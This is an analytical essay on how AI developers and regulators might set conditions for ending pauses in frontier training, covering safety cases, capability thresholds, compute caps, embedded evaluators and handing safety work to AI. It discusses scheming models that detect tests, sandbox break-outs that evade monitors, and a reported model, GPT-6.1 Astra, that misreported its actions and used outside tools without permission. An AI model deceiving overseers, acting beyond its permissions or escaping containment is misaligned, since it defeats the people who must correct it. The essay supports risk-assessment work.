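A pause needs a stated condition for ending. Safety research rarely has a clear end point, so without such a condition, commercial pressure will probably end the pause. As Tech Trenches points out, Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough to start the pretraining run it postponed. An outsider couldn't tell whether pretraining began because the work was finished or because a rival had released a better model.

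### Four ways to end a pause

A fixed date is the easiest condition to check, and a favourable report cannot bring it forward. But the date does not depend on whether the research has succeeded.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that requires particular safeguards. A company might decide that once a model can break into well-defended networks, it will train the model only on machines without internet access. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes early company policies that used such thresholds, set conditions for halting development if the safeguards were insufficient, and scheduled tests during training and before and after release.

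Thresholds work only if the tests detect the danger. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described new kinds of failure that its existing tests hadn't captured, which appeared during limited internal use of a long-running model. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The new tests were part of the condition for restarting, and OpenAI could write them only after it had seen the model fail.

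A safety case requires the developer to give positive reasons to believe that going ahead is safe, so missing evidence counts against going ahead. Under a strict safety-case rule, the outside testers' uncertainty about GPT-6 Astra would have been enough to stop its release.

The fourth option is a political decision. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved its guardrails, as Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Governments can weigh matters that no safety test covers, such as jobs or relations with China, but they still depend on someone's technical judgement.

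They may also be unable to agree. Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and that overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. The Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats in November, so even if they all voted together, they would need 11 more senators and up to 40 more representatives. Wiblin thinks narrower laws could pass, such as one requiring companies to protect their model weights from Chinese theft before they train more powerful models.

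### A safety case for a training run

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development, including training, as well as to release.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that aviation and nuclear engineers don't face.

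Suppose a company wants to continue such a run for another month. It could build its case in four steps.

1. **Claim.** The company states that another month of training, on particular machines and with particular tools, carries an acceptably small risk of harm to anyone outside. The claim doesn't cover release. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines are also limited to training.
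2. **Evidence.** For alignment, staff and AI agents check the training tasks for any that reward cheating. The company also measures how often the model recognises a test, and blocks the run above a set level. For containment, it uses earlier checkpoints of the model to attack its own sandbox, the closed environment in which the model works, and repairs the gaps they find. For monitoring, it measures how much misbehaviour its live monitor catches.
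3. **Argument.** The company explains why this evidence supports the claim. Using invented numbers, it might estimate a 10% chance that the model tries to break out, a 1% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% chance that the monitor misses a success. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance of an undetected break-out is 1 in 20,000.
4. **Review.** Other people look for mistakes. One might object that a model clever enough to escape the sandbox could also be good at fooling the monitor. If the monitor would miss half of all successful break-outs, the chance rises to 1 in 2,000.

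OpenAI would give several senior managers a veto over a training run, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

Mowshowitz would add vetoes for the board and for technical staff. He thinks the full list would be far better than current practice but still not enough for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wants companies to count an attempted break-out as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. That would improve the argument in step 3, because a company that records only successful break-outs can't estimate how often its models try.

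### How strong the evidence has to be

A high-assurance safety case has to show that the risk is very low, which is much harder than showing that nobody has found a problem. A target proposed in 2025 is a 0.25% chance that a company's AI causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, over the company's lifetime. If the company makes ten dangerous decisions in that time, each can add only about 0.025% to the risk.

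The hardest part may be ruling out a scheming model. The calculation uses odds, meaning the chance that the model is dangerous divided by the chance that it isn't:

new odds = old odds ÷ strength of the evidence

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the model were safe than if it were dangerous. A 20% risk means odds of 0.25, and a 0.25% risk means odds of about 0.0025, so lowering the risk estimate from 20% to 0.25% takes evidence with a strength of about 100.

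| Starting risk | Strength needed for a 5% target | For a 1% target | For a 0.25% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Already met | 3 | 12 |
| 20% | 5 | 25 | 100 |
| 50% | 19 | 99 | 399 |

Ordinary behavioural tests provide much less evidence than this. Suppose a safe model always passes a test, while a scheming model passes half the time because it recognises the test and behaves well. A pass then has a strength of 2, which lowers a 20% risk only to 11%. Seven independent passes would meet the strictest target. But a model that recognises one test may recognise the others, so later passes may add little.

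The 2025 estimate that used the 0.25% target also includes a much luckier case, with a probability of about 15%, in which everything researchers learn about scheming is reassuring and the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 3%. The company would still need to reduce the risk by a further factor of 12 to meet the target. It might achieve most of this by showing that its monitoring and containment would stop even a scheming model. A tenfold reduction would bring the risk to 0.31%, slightly above the target. The estimate gives a 40% chance that the company could not achieve even a tenfold reduction without becoming hopelessly uncompetitive.

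The estimated chance that companies would succeed in making such a safety case was under 20% for AI that is built within four years and outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. The estimate was this low partly because companies would also have to protect the model's weights from the best state hackers.

These percentages are personal judgements, and someone who starts out thinking that scheming is unlikely needs much less evidence. A looser target also reduces the evidence needed, but a 5% target means accepting a one-in-20 chance of catastrophe. The arithmetic is more reliable than the inputs, and it shows that good results on a few tests can't reduce a substantial risk to a tiny one, particularly if the model may know it is being tested.

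### Thresholds or compute caps

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about whether regulators can use such assessments to pace AI development now. Amodei wants companies to assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would also test the models. Companies could go ahead with a model that crossed a capability threshold only if safety and security had improved to match.

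This approach targets dangerous models and rewards companies that make progress on safety. A company that develops a much better monitor can continue sooner, whereas a cap on research compute slows careful and careless companies equally.

Lifland supports mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, and thinks the government should be able to block dangerous models rather than trust companies to weigh the public's interests. But he sees no way to avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He considers compute caps more promising, and refers to the group's *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* for its case against Amodei's approach.

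A threshold system works only if assessors judge every dangerous model correctly. If they have a 90% chance of stopping each one, the chance that they let through at least one of five is 41%. A cap doesn't depend on these judgements, so it keeps working even when nobody understands the newest model.

The argument for using caps first is therefore convincing while tests remain this weak. But a cap only delays a dangerous model without making it safer, so regulators still need a way to decide when to continue. They could set a cap now and raise it only after a company makes a good safety case. If they misjudged that case, development would speed up by a limited amount instead of losing its only restriction.

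The two sides also disagree about how long the wait will be. A threshold system suits people who expect to meet its conditions fairly soon, as Amodei does. If Lifland is right that safety will take many years, the same system would mean a long pause.

### Promises made under competition

Companies have weakened their promises to stop. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Anthropic's plan to develop an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. The comparison also shows that the reviewers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were mostly bodies within the company or its governing structure.

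In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's safety framework already had a similar exception. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic pledged in June to slow down only if every rival did the same.

The argument for such exceptions is serious. If a careful company stops alone, less careful ones take over the frontier, and the careful company can no longer use the most capable models to defend against theirs. But a promise that depends on a significant lead may seldom apply, because American companies' leads are so short. It also stops applying when competition is closest, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

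Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it was impossible to build AI safely. Outsiders can't check a condition that depends on what a company's leaders believe. The commitment would be much stronger if the company published the test result that would trigger a stop.

OpenAI used more specific conditions when it restarted work after the Hugging Face attack. It had paused the use of frontier models in its research systems wherever they could run code or reach the internet. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it then assessed each type of work before letting it resume. Some Astra training met the new security standards, while other work had to wait for engineers to upgrade its environment. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to secure systems.

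OpenAI kept the largest training run on hold while it used smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and the safeguards. This is a sensible way to end a pause, because the safer work can resume first and its results help decide what happens next. But OpenAI both chose the standards and judged whether it had met them.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September, OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model. Mowshowitz quotes the explanation Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, gave the Wall Street Journal. She said the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and didn't always tell users truthfully what it had done. It was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

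The decision shows that safety tests can stop a release even when competition is intense. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would withhold a model that customers wanted, because an assistant that misreports its own actions is a poor product as well as a safety problem. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, saying the model wouldn't have been good for users.

Checking only that each model is no worse than the last is also a weak standard, because a company can keep meeting it indefinitely even though none of its models is safe. Outsiders could see that GPT-6.1 Astra was never released, but they had to rely on OpenAI's account of the tests. OpenAI still hoped to build later GPT-6 models from the same base model.

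### Limiting AI relative to people

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed a further condition in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as confidence in safety methods grows and people become more capable. They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

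The proposal therefore requires more than an ordinary alignment test. A company could show that a system follows its instructions and still have to stop because people couldn't understand what the system was doing well enough to correct it. Altman and Brockman also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, a position close to Amodei's.

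They would measure capability mainly by perplexity, along with other tests. A perplexity of 8 means a model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

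Companies divide text into pieces differently, which makes their models' perplexities hard to compare. Suppose two models each give a certain word a probability of 1 in 16. If the first treats the word as one piece, its perplexity is 16. If the second splits it into two pieces and gives each a probability of 1 in 4, its perplexity is 4, even though it predicted the word no better.

Pachocki also accepts that perplexity misses improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without crossing a threshold. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, raises the broader objection in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier.

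Altman and Brockman would focus the first threshold on monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. This is the most usable part of the proposal, because testers can measure monitorability by planting sabotage and checking whether the monitor detects it. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures, because they come from the company's internal code.

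### Who checks the decision

OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before its release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an internal advisory group may review these decisions, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The committee is more independent than the managers running a project, but it is still part of OpenAI's governance.

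Paul Christiano, a member of that committee, thinks the world should probably slow down now, until it has the security, governance and risk management to stop later when it matters. Speaking only for himself in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and easily as they can. Getting from there to the 0.25% target would take evidence with a strength of about 400.

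Embedded evaluators could verify whether a company had met its own conditions for resuming a training run. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the US law firm Holland & Knight, describes them as working for an independent organisation such as METR but having continuing access to the company's systems, training processes and safety practices, much as employees do.

Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September, and the company has begun working with them. He now wants a law that requires every frontier company to accept them. Under his plan, evaluators would judge a company's safety practices, but the government would have the power to block a model. Without such a law, an evaluator who finds a problem may have to rely on persuasion or public criticism.

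Even companies that support full access have found it difficult to provide. Critics say evaluators can't yet see everything an employee can, because companies want to protect trade secrets. The public sees even less, as the redactions in METR's November report on Anthropic showed.

People also disagree about who should do the evaluations. The ChinaTalk discussion covers METR's "monopoly on trust" and the idea of jury duty for AI researchers. Relying on one organisation is risky because its mistakes would affect every company it evaluates. Choosing evaluators by lot would spread the power over these decisions, though many of the people with the right skills work for the companies or hope to.

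If AI companies shared the same conditions for continuing development, none could gain an advantage by judging itself leniently. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. But agreeing on when to stop or restart development raises the same antitrust problem as a joint pause, because a court could see the agreement as a way to restrict output. Holland & Knight considers existing legal protections only partial, so shared conditions may need support from the government or Congress.

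### Leaving later decisions to AI

People may eventually be unable to judge a safety case because the AI understands the subject much better than they do. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, considered this problem in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025). He argued that human researchers should aim to hand over the remaining safety work to trustworthy AI systems, instead of trying to make superintelligence safe themselves. His two main conditions were that the AI must be at least as capable at the work as the people it replaces and at least as trustworthy as them.

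Developers could test capability by giving an AI the records of past safety decisions and asking what it would have done. They would have to use unpublished cases, because the AI may have read about the famous ones in training. They would also need many cases, because an AI that decides 20 out of 20 correctly could still have an error rate of nearly 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing an error rate below 0.25% would take about 1,200 correct decisions in a row.

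Trustworthiness is harder to test. Researchers could deliberately train some models to scheme, then check whether their methods can tell these models from honest ones. If the methods clear 95% of the honest models and only 5% of the schemers, an honest model is 19 times as likely to be cleared as a schemer. Clearing a model with a 20% risk of scheming would then lower that risk to about 1.3%. But models trained to scheme may be easier to catch than models that started scheming without such training.

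The AI also has to remain trustworthy while it builds or approves more capable successors. Developers could hand over to one generation at a time and repeat the tests before each step. That takes time, and a company in a race would be tempted to let the first trusted AI approve all the later ones.

AI assistance doesn't remove the need for an early safety case. Suppose AI makes safety research three times as fast for one year and ten times as fast for the next. Researchers gain 11 extra years of work, or five and a half if they lose half to delays. More than four-fifths of the gain comes in the second year, when the AI is more powerful. People therefore need good reason to trust this more powerful AI before they can rely on most of the help.

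Small handovers have already begun. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's automated investigators examine suspicious activity by other models and pass likely violations to staff. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI expects models to soon do most of its security work.

A cautious next step would be to let an AI stop a training run but allow only people to restart it. A scheming AI could abuse even this power by stopping research that might expose it, so people would still have to review each stop.
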